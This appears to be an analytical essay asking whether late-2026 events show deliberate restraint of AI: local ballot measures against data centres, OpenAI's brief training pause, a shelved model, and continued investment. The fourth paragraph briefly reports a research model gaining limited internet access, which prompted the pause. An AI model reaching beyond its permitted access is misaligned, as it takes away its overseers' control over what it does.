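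On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Five measures banned all data centres, twelve banned some, and three, all in Maine, stopped development for six months. Nine of the 40 results were not binding.

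Voters' reasons were mostly local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

The votes closely resemble the early local opposition to reactors. They are deliberate decisions about particular sites, but not decisions to restrain AI. A company that cannot build in one Ohio town can try the next county, and the AI it trains there will be just as capable. The places that voted were also not a random sample, because more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which depend on organised opponents.

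Local opposition can still grow. The German anti-nuclear movement began with one village and later helped to close every reactor in the country. In a poll in October, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his Senate campaign there, calling the incumbent "the face of data centers", and won. If such campaigns lead to state or national restrictions, they could slow AI considerably without anyone having judged how dangerous the technology is.

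OpenAI's pause is a clearer example of people stopping because of danger. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. The eleven-day pause shows that a leading developer can stop when it wants to, but it is weak evidence about a halt lasting years, because OpenAI could expect to keep nearly all its future profits.

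OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in safety tests. Holding back a finished product because of its behaviour is deliberate restraint, and it probably cost OpenAI some revenue. But the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the episode is closer to withholding one faulty product than to giving up a technology.

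Investment kept growing through all of this. The four largest spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Their combined forecast for the year fell slightly in October, but only because Microsoft was waiting for delayed deliveries of computing capacity.

Investors may slow AI before voters or safety researchers do. On 30 October, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending. If disappointing returns lead companies to abandon half-built data centres while bans are spreading, people could easily mistakenly credit voters, much as they have credited protesters with stopping reactors that utilities no longer wanted.
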